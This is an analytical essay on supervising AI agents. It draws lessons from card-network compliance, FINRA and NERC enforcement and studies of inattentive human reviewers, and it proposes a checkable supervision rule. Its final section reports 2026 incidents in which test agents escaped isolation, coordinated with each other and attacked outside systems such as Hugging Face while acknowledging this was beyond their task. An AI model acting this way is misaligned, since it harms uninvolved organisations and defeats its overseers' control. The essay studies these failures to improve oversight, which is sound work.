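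Verizon, whose staff assess many large companies, has published the share of those companies that still met every requirement when assessors checked between yearly certifications. The share rose from about 11% in 2013 to 55% in 2016, fell to 28% in 2019 and recovered to 43% in 2020. These companies were Verizon's customers rather than a random sample, and a company failed if it missed even one of hundreds of requirements. Still, many companies that had passed an assessment did not stay compliant for a year.

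Two famous breaches happened at companies that had recently passed a security assessment. One was Heartland Payment Systems, a large American processor, which an assessor found compliant in April 2008. That year, intruders planted software that copied card numbers as they crossed the company's network, and prosecutors later put the number of stolen cards at about 130 million. Visa took Heartland off its list of compliant processors in March 2009 and restored it within a few months. Heartland agreed to pay up to $60 million to banks that had issued Visa cards.

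Target, the American retailer, was certified as meeting the card industry's security standard in September 2013. That November, thieves got in with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor and took about 40 million card numbers. Target's security software had raised alarms, but staff reviewed them and decided they didn't need immediate follow-up, so the alarms, like the 97 emails at Knight Capital, made no difference.

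After the Heartland breach, a Visa executive said that no breached company had been found compliant at the time of its breach. That may be true, but it is hard to test, because investigators who already know how the thieves got in can usually find a requirement the company missed. The certificate is also less useful to a merchant if it can pass its assessment and still be penalized for noncompliance after a breach. PCI DSS may still have reduced theft, but nobody knows how many breaches there would have been without it.

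Genesco, a shoe and hat retailer, challenged the system in court. Intruders had copied card data from its network during 2010. Visa collected about $13.3 million from Genesco's two acquirers, Wells Fargo and Fifth Third, and the banks took the money from Genesco. Of this, $10,000 was fines for breaking the standard, and nearly all the rest was meant to cover the issuing banks' losses.

Genesco sued Visa in 2013, relying partly on the banks' rights under their contracts with the network. Genesco argued that it had complied with PCI DSS, that Visa had no proof the thieves had taken the accounts in question, and that the charges were penalties that contract law forbids. The judge refused to dismiss the case, but the companies settled before trial, so no court decided whether the charges were lawful. A small merchant is unlikely to spend years in court against Visa, even with a strong case. A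 broker fined by FINRA, by contrast, can appeal to the SEC without having to pay first and sue afterwards.

### One purchase by an agent

Card networks built their fraud checks around human shoppers. An agent that pays through a website often runs in a data centre, doesn't type at human speed and can't receive a code by text message. The law firm FBT Gibbons explains that the standard online check may therefore flag the agent as suspicious and require proof that a person is present, which the agent can't give. The networks needed a way to recognize an agent and to prove that its user had told it to buy something.

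Visa illustrates its scheme, Visa Intelligent Commerce, with a cardholder named Julie who wants a pair of shoes. Visa describes the product as still in development. With details from its technical guides, the purchase works like this:

1. The company that provides the agent registers it. Visa requires approval, certification and an entry in its agent registry before the agent can make real purchases.
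2. Julie adds her card. Her bank confirms who she is, and Visa replaces the card number with a token, a substitute number that only this agent can use. She also sets up a passkey, a digital key on her own device.
3. She chooses the shoes and uses the passkey to confirm her instruction to buy them.
4. The agent asks for payment credentials for that shop and that amount. Visa checks the request against Julie's instruction.
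5. The agent contacts the shop with a digital signature. Under Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol*, the shop uses the agent's public key to check that the message came from an approved agent and that nobody has altered it.
6. The agent hands over the credentials, and the shop asks for payment through its acquirer. Visa checks that this request matches the credentials it issued.

Julie approves this payment before the agent makes it. If the agent were tricked into sending the money to another shop, the mismatch with what she approved should stop the payment. The signature shows which agent made the request, but not whether the agent chose sensibly or whether Julie looked at the price.

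Users don't have to approve each purchase. PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers* reports that users can set spending limits and permitted types of merchant in advance, or ask for approval prompts at the time of purchase. PYMNTS's *Visa Debuts Agentic Program to Help Banks Test AI Payments* reports that in a test by the Spanish bank Santander, an agent bought a book without manual input from the consumer.

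Mastercard also registers and verifies agents before they may use its network. It worked with Google to develop a shared format for recording what a buyer authorized. The specification, agent-intent's *Verifiable Intent*, has an "immediate" mode, in which the buyer confirms the final purchase, and an "autonomous" mode, in which the buyer sets limits and the agent chooses. In autonomous mode, for example, a buyer could tell the agent to buy a tennis racket and some balls for under $300 from a particular shop. The buyer's bank vouches for her identity, she signs the limits, and the agent signs a record of what it bought. An autonomous authorization can last from 24 hours to 30 days, according to a summary by the Legal Context Protocol.

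Google's own scheme, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), shows different parts of the record to different parties. The merchant sees a "checkout mandate" about the goods, while the payment companies and the merchant's processor see a "payment mandate" about the money. AP2 calls a mandate "open" while it contains only the user's limits and "closed" once it covers a specific purchase. Either the user or the agent can authorize the closed checkout mandate, so a purchase can be recorded as authorized even if no person saw it.

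### Approval, limits and liability in the 2026 rules

Visa released its framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). The law firm Goodwin writes in *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) that a company providing such agents must register with Visa, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce controls that match what the user delegated, and keep records of each transaction. As of April, FBT Gibbons found no mention of agents in Mastercard's public transaction rules, and Mastercard was working through its product programs instead.

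The duties that Goodwin lists don't include human approval of each purchase. The user decides how much to delegate, and the provider must keep the agent within those limits. These duties therefore allow a user to set a high limit and never check on the agent again. Goodwin advises companies to have the agent pause for confirmation when the merchant or the amount is unusual, but doesn't present this as a Visa rule. It also notes that making users review the terms of every purchase would reduce the risk but make the product less attractive. Providers compete for users, so they have a reason to ask for approval less often.

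Who pays for an agent's wrong purchase depends on the payment method. If an American consumer gives an agent a debit card, federal rules presume that she authorized the payment, even if the agent went beyond her instructions. FBT Gibbons gives the example of an agent that buys the wrong replacement filter at double the price, which the consumer may have no right to dispute as an unauthorized payment.

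With a credit card, a user can dispute goods that she didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed, and in practice the merchant bears the loss. Some cases fit neither category well, such as Goodwin's example of an agent that books a flight matching every stated preference but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. Nobody told the agent that the ticket had to be usable, and the law doesn't settle whether the user or the agent's provider should pay. Complying with Visa's rules may protect the provider from network fines, but not from a lawsuit by the user.

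Mastercard's position on fraud seems a little clearer. According to the payments company Eco, the card's issuing bank bears fraud losses if the token was valid and the payment stayed within the user's limits, and consumers keep their usual right to dispute a charge. This doesn't settle who pays when an agent makes a bad purchase and no fraud is involved. Visa's own consultants write that the industry still needs liability frameworks for purchases made with no human present. According to the payments company Chargeflow, no law in force in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom as of November 2026 was written for agent purchases.

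### Could card contracts set a minimum for supervision?

The networks could add a minimum level of human supervision fairly easily, since they already decide which agents may make payments and their systems compare each payment with an instruction. Visa could require the user's passkey for any payment above a certain amount or to a new merchant, and refuse to issue credentials without it. This would be easier to enforce than most of PCI DSS, because the network would see every payment instead of relying on a yearly assessment. The main weakness is that tired users might confirm every payment without checking it.

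Visa also penalizes bad results without monitoring how anyone supervises. Its monitoring program applies when fraud and disputes exceed 1.5% for a merchant, or 0.5% for an acquirer, according to Digital Transactions' *A Year into VAMP, Visa Issues New Dispute Resolution Tools* (2026). A similar limit for agent providers would make careless agents expensive for them, even if users clicked "approve" every time. It would work better against frequent small mistakes than against a rare disaster, which would barely change the percentage.

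It is less certain that the networks would want such a minimum. They earn money when people pay by card, so they have good reasons to prevent fraud and few to slow down purchases that users don't dispute. Rivals including Coinbase, Stripe and Google have also launched payment schemes or standards for agents (Fortune, 2026), so a provider that found Visa's approval rules annoying could move some payments elsewhere. Coinbase's x402 lets an agent pay in stablecoins, digital tokens usually tied to the dollar, without human involvement, but it gives consumers no right to reverse a payment, according to FBT Gibbons.

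Card rules would also not cover the invoice fraud at the wholesaler, because its agent pays suppliers from a bank account, so state law on commercial payments would apply. If the bank followed a reasonable security procedure that the wholesaler had agreed to, the wholesaler would generally be bound by the payment, even if it never authorized it. That would give the wholesaler a strong reason to supervise the agent, but Knight Capital had an even stronger reason to supervise its trading software and did not do so adequately.

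Most of the other agents that might need supervision don't buy anything, so they never request a credential from Visa. Examples include an agent that deletes a customer database and one that sends false statements to a broker's clients. Visa also wouldn't notice an unregistered agent that types its user's card number into an ordinary checkout page, unless the fraud checks caught it.

The networks could reach some of these agents through the companies that sell them, since many customers pay for AI subscriptions by card. Mastercard has already set rules that had little to do with the safety of card data. In 2021 it began requiring banks that serve adult websites to make sure the sites verify the age and identity of the people shown and review content before publication. A network could likewise refuse to process payments to a developer whose agents lack a working off switch.

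That would give a few payment companies a great deal of power over AI, and developers would have no agency to appeal to. It would also miss businesses that pay their AI suppliers by bank transfer or use freely available models.

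## Do self-regulators punish their own members?

The companies that FINRA and NERC police also fund them, so both bodies have a reason to be lenient. They do punish members. FINRA bars or suspends several hundred people a year, and NERC has helped impose penalties of $10 million or more. But FINRA expels only a handful of firms a year, and most violations of grid standards end without a fine. This could be leniency, or firms could be finding and fixing most problems before any harm occurs.

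### FINRA's penalties since 2014

FINRA ordered $134 million in fines in 2014 and barred or suspended nearly 1,200 people, as Eisenberg reported in *2015 FINRA Enforcement Actions* (2016). The table adds figures for 2015 from Fede's *FINRA Disciplinary Review*, for 2016 from InvestmentNews' *Finra restitutions more than doubled in 2017, disciplinary actions study finds*, and for later years from FINRA's *Key Statistics*. From 2020, the fines include disgorgement, the profits that offenders must give up. Restitution is money returned to customers.

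| Year | Fines | Restitution | People barred or suspended | Firms expelled or suspended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $134m | $32m | Nearly 1,200 | 23 |
| 2015 | $95m | $96m | About 1,200 | 56 |
| 2016 | $176m | $28m | 1,244 | 24 (expelled only) |
| 2020 | $61m | $25m | 621 | 4 |
| 2021 | $98m | $47m | 655 | 4 |
| 2022 | $64m | $26m | 555 | 10 |
| 2023 | $103m | $8m | 435 | 9 |
| 2024 | $76m | $24m | 536 | 8 |

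Fines vary a lot from year to year because a few big cases dominate them. The number of people and firms that FINRA removes from the business, temporarily or permanently, has fallen by more than half, while the number of brokers has barely changed and the number of firms has fallen by only about a fifth. Financial Planning's *A 'kinder, gentler' FINRA* put the membership at 3,378 firms and about 620,000 brokers, which would mean FINRA barred or suspended roughly one broker in 1,200 in 2024.

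The law firm Eversheds Sutherland, which counts FINRA's published cases, gets a lower total. Its count fell 22%, from 552 in 2024 to 431 in 2025, while fines rose from $59 million to $75 million, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026). A single $26 million fine against the broker Robinhood, partly for poor supervision, accounts for the rise. Customers got back only about $15 million, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers*.

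FINRA's latest drop in enforcement cases may mean that it has become more lenient, but there are other possible explanations. Its statistics leave out cases that it settled informally, and a partner at Eversheds Sutherland points out that customers complain less when share prices are rising. The SEC, a government agency, also brought fewer cases. Its 313 stand-alone enforcement actions in fiscal 2025 were 27% fewer than in 2024 and the lowest number in ten years, according to Chief Investment Officer's *FINRA Enforcement Cases Fell in 2025, While Settlement Volume Rose*. So self-regulation alone probably doesn't explain FINRA's drop.

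Executives of small brokerages have long complained that FINRA goes after them because they can't afford to fight. Another law firm counted 103 FINRA cases against small firms in 2025, 27% more than in 2024, even though FINRA's total fell (InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA’s ire*). This gives the complaint some support, but nearly nine in ten of FINRA's members are small, so we would expect most cases against firms to involve small ones.

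### Brokers who keep working after misconduct

Penalty statistics don't measure how much misconduct goes unpunished. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) addresses this with data from BrokerCheck, FINRA's public database of brokers' records, which includes customers' disputes as well as disciplinary cases. Of the 1.2 million financial advisers in the data, which cover 2005 to 2015, about 7% had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms the share was above 15%. Roughly a third of those with a record had offended more than once.

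About half of the advisers lost their jobs after misconduct. An earlier version, by Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016), found that 44% of those who lost their jobs got another in the industry, within a year according to PLANADVISER's *Many Advisers With Misconduct Records Are Reemployed*. Together with the half who kept their jobs, that would leave around seven in ten still in the industry a year later. The earlier version also found that past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

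Some of these advisers may have done nothing wrong, since a firm might settle a weak complaint when a hearing would cost more. But the records probably wouldn't predict new misconduct so well if most of them were undeserved. The records are public, yet many small investors don't know they exist, so a firm can hire an adviser with a bad record without losing those customers.

Brokers can also ask to have a complaint erased, which FINRA calls expungement. Honigsberg and Jacob (2021) studied 6,660 requests in *Deleting Misconduct* and found that about 70% succeeded. Brokers who had erased a complaint were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to engage in new misconduct, so many of the erased complaints would have been useful warnings. Egan and colleagues could count only the complaints that remained. Arbitrators often heard only the broker's side, because customers who had already settled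 had little reason to attend the hearing and object. In October 2023 FINRA introduced deadlines for these requests. When a broker makes the request separately from a customer's case, three specially trained arbitrators must now approve it unanimously.

FINRA has also begun to act on firms' past records. Under Rule 4111, in force since January 2022, it compares each firm's disciplinary history and complaints with those of firms of similar size. It can require the firms with the worst records to put money into an account they can't draw on without its permission. A firm that meets the threshold for the first time may instead dismiss enough staff to fall below it. The rule lets FINRA act before more customers lose money, but it relies on complaints and penalties already on file.

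### Madoff, Stanford and the government's own record

After two frauds came to light within a few months of each other, FINRA's board appointed a committee to examine FINRA's own failures. Bernard Madoff's firm, a FINRA member, had cheated clients of many billions of dollars, and Allen Stanford's firm had sold about $7 billion of fraudulent certificates of deposit from a bank in Antigua. The committee, led by Charles Bowsher, a former head of the government's audit office, reported in October 2009.

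The committee found that at least five sources had given FINRA's predecessor credible warnings about Stanford between 2003 and 2005. Staff did not pursue the suspected fraud, partly because they doubted that the certificates were securities and so fell under their authority. Madoff ran his fraud through an investment advisory business, which FINRA had no power to inspect. Even so, the committee thought examiners of his brokerage had come across facts worth following up.

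The SEC had authority over investment advisers, and it did no better. Its inspector general found that the agency had received six substantive complaints about Madoff since 1992 and had examined or investigated him several times without uncovering the fraud. SEC examiners in Fort Worth had suspected Stanford since 1997, but enforcement staff took no meaningful action until 2005. These cases show that a self-regulator can miss an enormous fraud by a member, but they are poor evidence that a government agency would have caught it.

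Few studies can compare enforcers well, because brokers all have the same self-regulator. *Does Regulatory Jurisdiction Affect the Quality of Investment-Adviser Regulation?* (Charoenwong, Kwan and Umar, 2019) uses a 2012 change that moved mid-sized investment advisers from the SEC to state regulators. Compared with advisers whose regulator stayed the same, complaints against those who moved rose by 30 to 40% of the usual rate. This is good evidence that the choice of enforcer affects how firms behave. But both enforcers were public, so the study doesn't show whether a private one would do worse.

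By 1975, experience had exposed gaps in self-regulators' work, and Congress responded by giving the SEC more power to review their disciplinary decisions, change their rules and enforce the law directly, according to the Cato Institute.

### Most grid violations end without a fine

NERC can't realistically expel a utility, because the utility's customers would lose their electricity. It relies on fines and on getting companies to fix their violations. NERC and its regional bodies received 1,562 reports of possible violations in the United States in 2024 and dealt with 1,812, many of them from earlier years, according to NERC's *Compliance Filing of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (2025). Another 863 arrived in the first half of 2025. Companies found nearly 80% of these through their own checks, and fewer than 10% of the cases NERC dealt with in that period posed a moderate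 or serious risk (NERC's *Compliance Monitoring and Enforcement Program Mid-Year Report* (2025)).

A violation that poses minimal risk usually becomes a "compliance exception", which carries no fine if the company fixes the fault. A second route without a fine, "Find, Fix, Track and Report", can also cover moderate risks. ReliabilityFirst, the regional body for an area that includes Ohio, used these two routes for about 78% of the cases it dealt with from January to late July 2026, according to its *Risk and Compliance Committee Agenda* (2026).

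Even these simple cases have taken more than 16 months on average over five years. The companies were faster, and made about 80% of their completed repairs within six months of reporting the fault. NERC's paperwork backlog fell by nearly half in 2025, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Says Violation Backlog Dropped in 2025* (2026).

FERC checks whether NERC is too lenient. Each year, staff from both organizations review a sample of the cases closed by these two routes, and RTO Insider's *FERC, NERC Praise Low-Risk Violation Handling* (2025) reports that one such review found no problems. NERC also told FERC that it had closed 4,884 minimal-risk cases as compliance exceptions over five years and had withdrawn only about 0.3% of them at FERC staff's request. This suggests that NERC rarely closes a case this way when it shouldn't. Both checks cover only cases already on file, so they can't reveal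 faults that companies miss or hide.

### Two large penalties

On 26 February 2008, an engineer from Florida Power and Light (FPL) went to test a faulty switch at a substation in Miami. He disabled two layers of protection that would have contained a fault. He told a dispatcher about only the first, and the dispatcher didn't understand that any protection was off. The system operator, who supervised the dispatchers, knew about neither, and his screens gave no warning. The equipment ran without this protection for 37 minutes before the switch failed, and about 950,000 customer accounts lost power for up to three hours.

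FPL agreed to pay $25 million without admitting a violation, according to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2009). The US Treasury and NERC received $10 million each, and FPL could spend the other $5 million on improvements that the standards didn't require. Ten months before the blackout, NERC and its regional body in Florida had reviewed FPL and concluded that it had dealt with their earlier recommendations, including one about overseeing dispatchers.

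FERC's own enforcement staff led the investigation, according to Morgan Lewis (2009). This was probably fortunate, because the regional body would almost certainly have had to investigate its own contractor. It had hired FPL's control room to coordinate the grid for the whole region, and the system operator on duty that day was also acting as its coordinator.

In the second case, in January 2019, NERC announced a $10 million settlement with a company over 127 violations of physical and computer security standards, none of which had caused a blackout. NERC blamed a lack of management engagement and withheld the company's name for security reasons, but industry sources identified it as Duke Energy (Sobczak and Behr, *Duke agreed to pay record fine for lax security*, 2019). The previous record for security violations was $2.7 million.

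Duke's $10 million penalty was about $79,000 per violation, and equaled less than four hours of the company's average revenue in 2018. Mabee argues in *Duke Redux* that earlier leniency had failed, because NERC's enforcers had fined Duke just $5,000 in 2010 for breaking some of the same security rules. NERC found management failures across several sites, which a $5,000 fine was unlikely to prevent. The repeat violations alone are weaker evidence that leniency failed, because a company with thousands of devices might well break one of those rules twice in nine years.

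Duke had reported most of the violations itself, according to CIO Dive. The case shows that NERC can punish a company before anything goes wrong, but NERC relied on Duke for much of the evidence. If honest reports often led to large fines, other utilities might search less carefully for their own mistakes.

### Has the grid become more reliable?

Low fines would matter less if the standards had clearly made the grid more reliable. NERC's *2024 Performance Assessment Highlights ERO Enterprise Collaboration, Innovation, and Improved Grid Performance* (2024) credits NERC and its partners with "high and improving grid performance" from 2019 to 2023. That may be right, but it is hard to confirm.

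The first standards took effect nationwide on one day in June 2007, so there was no group of similar American utilities without them to use as a comparison. Utilities also had other reasons to improve after the 2003 blackout, and better sensors, new kinds of power plant and the weather have all affected reliability since. Large blackouts are too rare for comparing the number before and after 2007 to settle the question. NERC's yearly reliability review covers trends across the industry, not individual companies (NERC's *State of Reliability Overview* (2025)). Without data on individual companies, nobody can check whether those with fewer violations also had fewer failures.

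Customers' power outages are also a poor measure of how well NERC's standards work. Excluding major storms and similar events, the average American customer has lost power for about two hours a year since 2013, with little change. Most of those outages start on local lines, which the standards don't cover.

A regulator could punish every violation of its rules and still not prevent disasters that the rules don't cover. The worst failure since 2007 came in February 2021, when extreme cold shut down power plants and gas supplies in Texas and grid operators had to cut off up to 20,000 megawatts of demand. FERC and NERC had recommended better protection against cold after a similar freeze in 2011, but no mandatory standard required it. Tree trimming had also been recommended but not required before 2003.

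Tree trimming might now allow a fairer test. The standard covers lines of 200 kilovolts and above but only a few smaller ones. If tree-related failures had fallen faster on lines just above that threshold than on lines just below it, the standard would be a likely cause. The difference would be harder to detect where utilities trim along both kinds of line at once. ReliabilityFirst still listed contact between trees and power lines among its enforcement concerns in August 2026.

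### Leniency or early correction?

Small fines can be sensible. A utility that finds an outdated password, reports it and changes it has done what the regulator wants, and a fine might discourage it from reporting the next problem. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found some support for this in American environmental law. Companies that voluntarily reported their own violations to the government later complied better and had fewer accidental toxic releases, even though regulators inspected them less.

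A lenient regulator would produce very similar statistics. NERC treats a high volume of self-reports as a sign that companies are good at finding their own faults. But suppose that companies report 800 violations and auditors find another 200. The companies have found 80% of the known violations, whether or not another 4,000 remain undiscovered.

Random audits could distinguish these cases. If auditors chose what to inspect without looking at the companies' reports and found 50 violations, companies should already have reported about 40 of them in the first case, but only about eight in the second. NERC's regional bodies instead concentrate on the biggest risks, which helps more to prevent blackouts but makes it harder to estimate how many violations they miss.

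The number of reported violations doesn't settle the matter either. Reported violations of the security standards in the western United States rose by 50% in four years, according to WECC's *Oversight Trends Update* (2026). Companies may have become better at finding faults or worse at preventing them, and new versions of the standards can also change the number.

Repeat violations would be more revealing. In fewer than 16% of NERC's moderate and serious cases over five years, the company's similar past conduct counted against it. But NERC counts a case only if the regional body treated the earlier violation as a reason for tougher action, so a regional body that became more lenient would report fewer such cases even if companies repeated violations just as often. NERC told FERC in 2025 that it would also track serious violations that followed a failed repair, which should be harder to distort.

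The most useful data would show how often companies reoffend after similar violations, where some were fined and others weren't. If the companies that weren't fined reoffended no more often than those that were, this would favour early correction. Regulators tend to fine the worst offenders, so researchers would need to compare cases where the decision could have gone either way. For brokers, they could compare the number of new complaints against a firm that FINRA fined with the number against a similar firm that it didn't.

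### Violations that nobody reports

FINRA received nearly 12,000 complaints directly from investors in 2024, and NERC learns of most violations from the utilities themselves. Neither complaints nor self-reports would help much in catching a manager at a wholesaler who approves an AI agent's payments without reading them. The wholesaler's suppliers can't see how she works, and the software records each approval as normal. She is unlikely to report herself, and her employer may not find out until the agent pays a fraudster.

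Some failures of supervision can be proved even when no one was harmed. In a case in FINRA's *Disciplinary Actions December 2025* (2025), a brokerage had no record of inspecting two of its branches, hadn't carried out the yearly tests of its supervisory controls, and hadn't obtained the required certificates from its chief executive. It had also missed the 2020 inspection of a supervisory office, about five years before the case was reported. A self-regulator for AI could handle missing approvals the same way, though preferably sooner, if companies had to keep records of approvals.

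A careless approval leaves the same record as a careful one, so the self-regulator would have to test the reviewers to detect carelessness. For example, it could put a false invoice among the real ones and see whether the manager stops it. It could test each company only occasionally, so the penalty for failing would have to be large, as in the five-firm example. FINRA and NERC seldom impose large penalties on companies that have done no visible harm.

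Companies could run far more of these tests themselves. NERC's approach would suit a company that reported its own failures and retrained its reviewers, since a fine would only discourage it from testing. But a company has little reason to test its reviewers unless it expects to pay much more if somebody else finds the problem first.

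## What would a minimum supervision rule for AI agents require?

A self-regulator can punish poor supervision fairly only if its rule states exactly what a company must do. The draft rule below has six parts, each written in a vague version and a version that an examiner could check. The numbers are guesses that a drafting committee would have to adjust.

| Part | Too vague to check | Checkable |
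|---|---|---|
| Responsible person | Firms shall ensure appropriate human oversight. | A register names an employee and a deputy for each agent. Both may stop it without asking anyone, and one is on duty whenever it runs. |
| Permitted actions | Agents shall operate within suitable limits. | A dated list states which systems the agent may reach and what it may do there. Software blocks everything else, and the firm tests the block before first use and after every change. |
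| Approval | Significant actions shall receive human review where appropriate. | The agent may not pay a new or changed account, permanently delete records or widen its own access until a named employee approves that particular action. |
| Stopping | Humans shall be able to intervene. | Every three months, somebody stops the agent while it is working. It must halt within 60 seconds, and the firm records the result. |
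| Workload | Reviewers shall have sufficient time. | No reviewer decides more than 50 actions a day. Any others wait. |
| Incidents | Firms shall report serious incidents promptly. | The firm reports any action outside the list within three days of discovering it, and explains the cause within 60 days. |

To check the first part, an examiner could pick a night from the previous month, look up who was on duty and phone that person. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* observes that companies asked to document human oversight tend to point to an organizational chart. A chart shows who manages the accounts department, but not who could have stopped the agent at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. Keeping someone on call all night is expensive for a small wholesaler, which could instead switch the agent off when the office closes.

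The wholesaler's list of permitted actions would allow the agent only to read invoices and purchase orders and to pay existing accounts up to a set amount. An examiner can test whether other actions are blocked by instructing the agent to take one.

Approval has to cover one particular action because people readily give standing permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users of the company's coding agent had at some point turned off requests for approval or clicked "don't ask again" for typed commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests turned off. The draft wouldn't let the person using the agent give standing permission.

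The stop test should also show what state the agent leaves behind. If the agent stops halfway through a batch of payments, the manager needs to know which suppliers it has already paid.

### Approve everything, or check a sample?

Suppose a large company's agents take 20,000 actions a day. If a person spends 30 seconds approving each one, the approvals take about 167 hours a day, which would require 21 full-time reviewers working without breaks. Many companies would give up their agents rather than pay for that.

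Checking a 5% sample of the day's actions takes about 8 hours, so one person can do it. But if 20 of those actions are faulty, the sample contains one of them on average, and on about 36% of days it contains none. Because sampling misses an average of 19 out of 20 mistakes, it is a poor way to stop any particular one, but it is a reasonable way to learn how often an agent goes wrong. Over 20 working days, the reviewer would see about 20 faulty actions, enough to notice if the error rate doubled.

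The draft instead requires approval for a few risky kinds of action. If these make up 1% of the total, the company must review 200 actions a day. At five minutes each, which is enough time to telephone a supplier, the reviews take about 17 hours. If each reviewer handles at most 50 a day, the company needs four people for about half of each day. This works only if most of the harmful mistakes are among those 200 actions. An overpayment to a familiar account wouldn't be among them, so the company would still want to check a sample of the rest.

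All of this arithmetic assumes that reviewers recognize every faulty action they see, which they don't.

### Do reviewers notice errors?

Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous command when a coding agent asked for approval. It ran the test before making "auto mode" its coding agent's default. In that mode, software checks each action instead of asking the user. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the command in one approval request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

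If the 21 reviewers did no better than these testers, they would catch fewer than three of the day's 20 faulty actions. The person checking the sample would catch about one faulty action every seven working days.

Anthropic had a commercial reason to show that manual approval works badly, and the testers had no code of their own at risk. An accounts manager who would have to explain a stolen payment may be more careful than they were. But in ordinary use, developers approve 97% of the agent's requests. Most of those requests are presumably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that nobody reads them. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before it starts work. They may prefer a different plan, but the contrast suggests that people pay more attention to a few substantial decisions than to many small ones, which favours requiring approval for only a short list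 of actions.

The drop from 17% to 5% also supports a workload limit. But even the fresh testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands, so a limit can't be the main safeguard.

Even people who take their time struggle to catch less obvious errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. Some of the agent's solutions contained a fault that the automatic checks missed, and participants fixed it in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a reviewer's assurance that she checked carefully is weak evidence that she did.

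Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they dealt with the fault and 5.8 minutes on the others, though part of the extra time may have gone to the repair. An examiner could still reasonably ask about an approval that took two seconds. A slow approval proves less, since the reviewer may have been doing something else.

Attention also seemed to fade quickly after an obvious failure. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came in the very next task, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This is weak evidence, because the second group included only six people and participants overall did no better after an obvious failure than before one.

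A clearer display of an agent's work may not make human review more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. One participant read in the agent's log that it had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart held two. The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and they were more confident when they missed an error. A moderate benefit could easily go undetected in a study this small. Even so, a supervision rule shouldn't treat a good display as proof that someone reviewed the agent's work well.

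Software did much better than people in Anthropic's experiment, blocking 89% of the dangerous commands. Human testers caught only six that the software would have allowed. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions in which users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users often choose their own mode, so some of this gap may reflect different kinds of work.

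A minimum rule therefore shouldn't require human approval where software is more reliable. The responsible person could decide what the software blocks and handle the cases it refers to her. The invoice with a new account number would be one of these, because only the supplier can confirm the number.

### Signatures without attention

Even under all six parts of the draft, reviewers could approve everything without reading it, and Anthropic's results suggest that this would be common. Examiners can measure the problem with planted errors, such as a false invoice among real ones.

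A handful of planted errors isn't enough. If the pass mark is four of five planted errors, a reviewer who catches only half of all errors would still pass almost one time in five. With 20 planted errors and a pass mark of 16, the same reviewer would pass less than 1% of the time, and one who catches 90% of errors would fail only about 4% of the time. The examiner would need to spread the 20 errors over several weeks so they didn't stand out. The examiner would also have to count how many genuine actions each reviewer refused, because anyone can catch every error by refusing everything.

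The examiner should choose which errors to plant, since a company would be tempted to choose easy ones. Approving a planted error must do no harm. In Anthropic's study, for example, the dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

Setting the pass mark is harder. If ordinary reviewers catch about 14% of dangerous actions, a mark of 80% would fail nearly every company. A self-regulator could begin by requiring companies to take the tests and report their scores, then set a mark once it knew what good reviewers can achieve. If even good reviewers usually missed a certain kind of error, the self-regulator should stop counting human approval as a safeguard against it and require an automatic limit instead.

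Testing might also improve attention. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks. Participants fixed 28% of the hidden faults before seeing their results and 51% afterwards, though practice could explain some of the improvement.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate. About 700 of them joined the attack, and METR quotes agents acknowledging that the attack was outside their assigned task. By September, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models gained access to outside organizations' systems during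 tests.

These were tests that developers ran or commissioned, and some of the models were for internal use only. A rule that covered only agents working for customers would have missed them. If the draft had applied to tests, some of its provisions would have helped much more than others.

The list of permitted actions fits Anthropic's cases best. The instructions said each model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. None specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. The draft would have required both a list and a test of the block on internet access. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

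The list alone would have been less reliable. When Anthropic reran parts of one case with added clues that the attack was unauthorized, the model went ahead much less often. In another case, a different model stopped only when Anthropic gave it unmistakable evidence that it was on the real internet.

Blocking the internet altogether isn't always possible. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave agents internet access for its tests. It counted 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. For such a test, the list would have to name the outside systems the agent may use, and the software would have to block the rest.

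OpenAI's case shows the limits of naming a person who can stop an agent. On-call staff received an alert on 27 June and decided that the test didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A month earlier, an internal team had noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the people leading the response to a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant this was.

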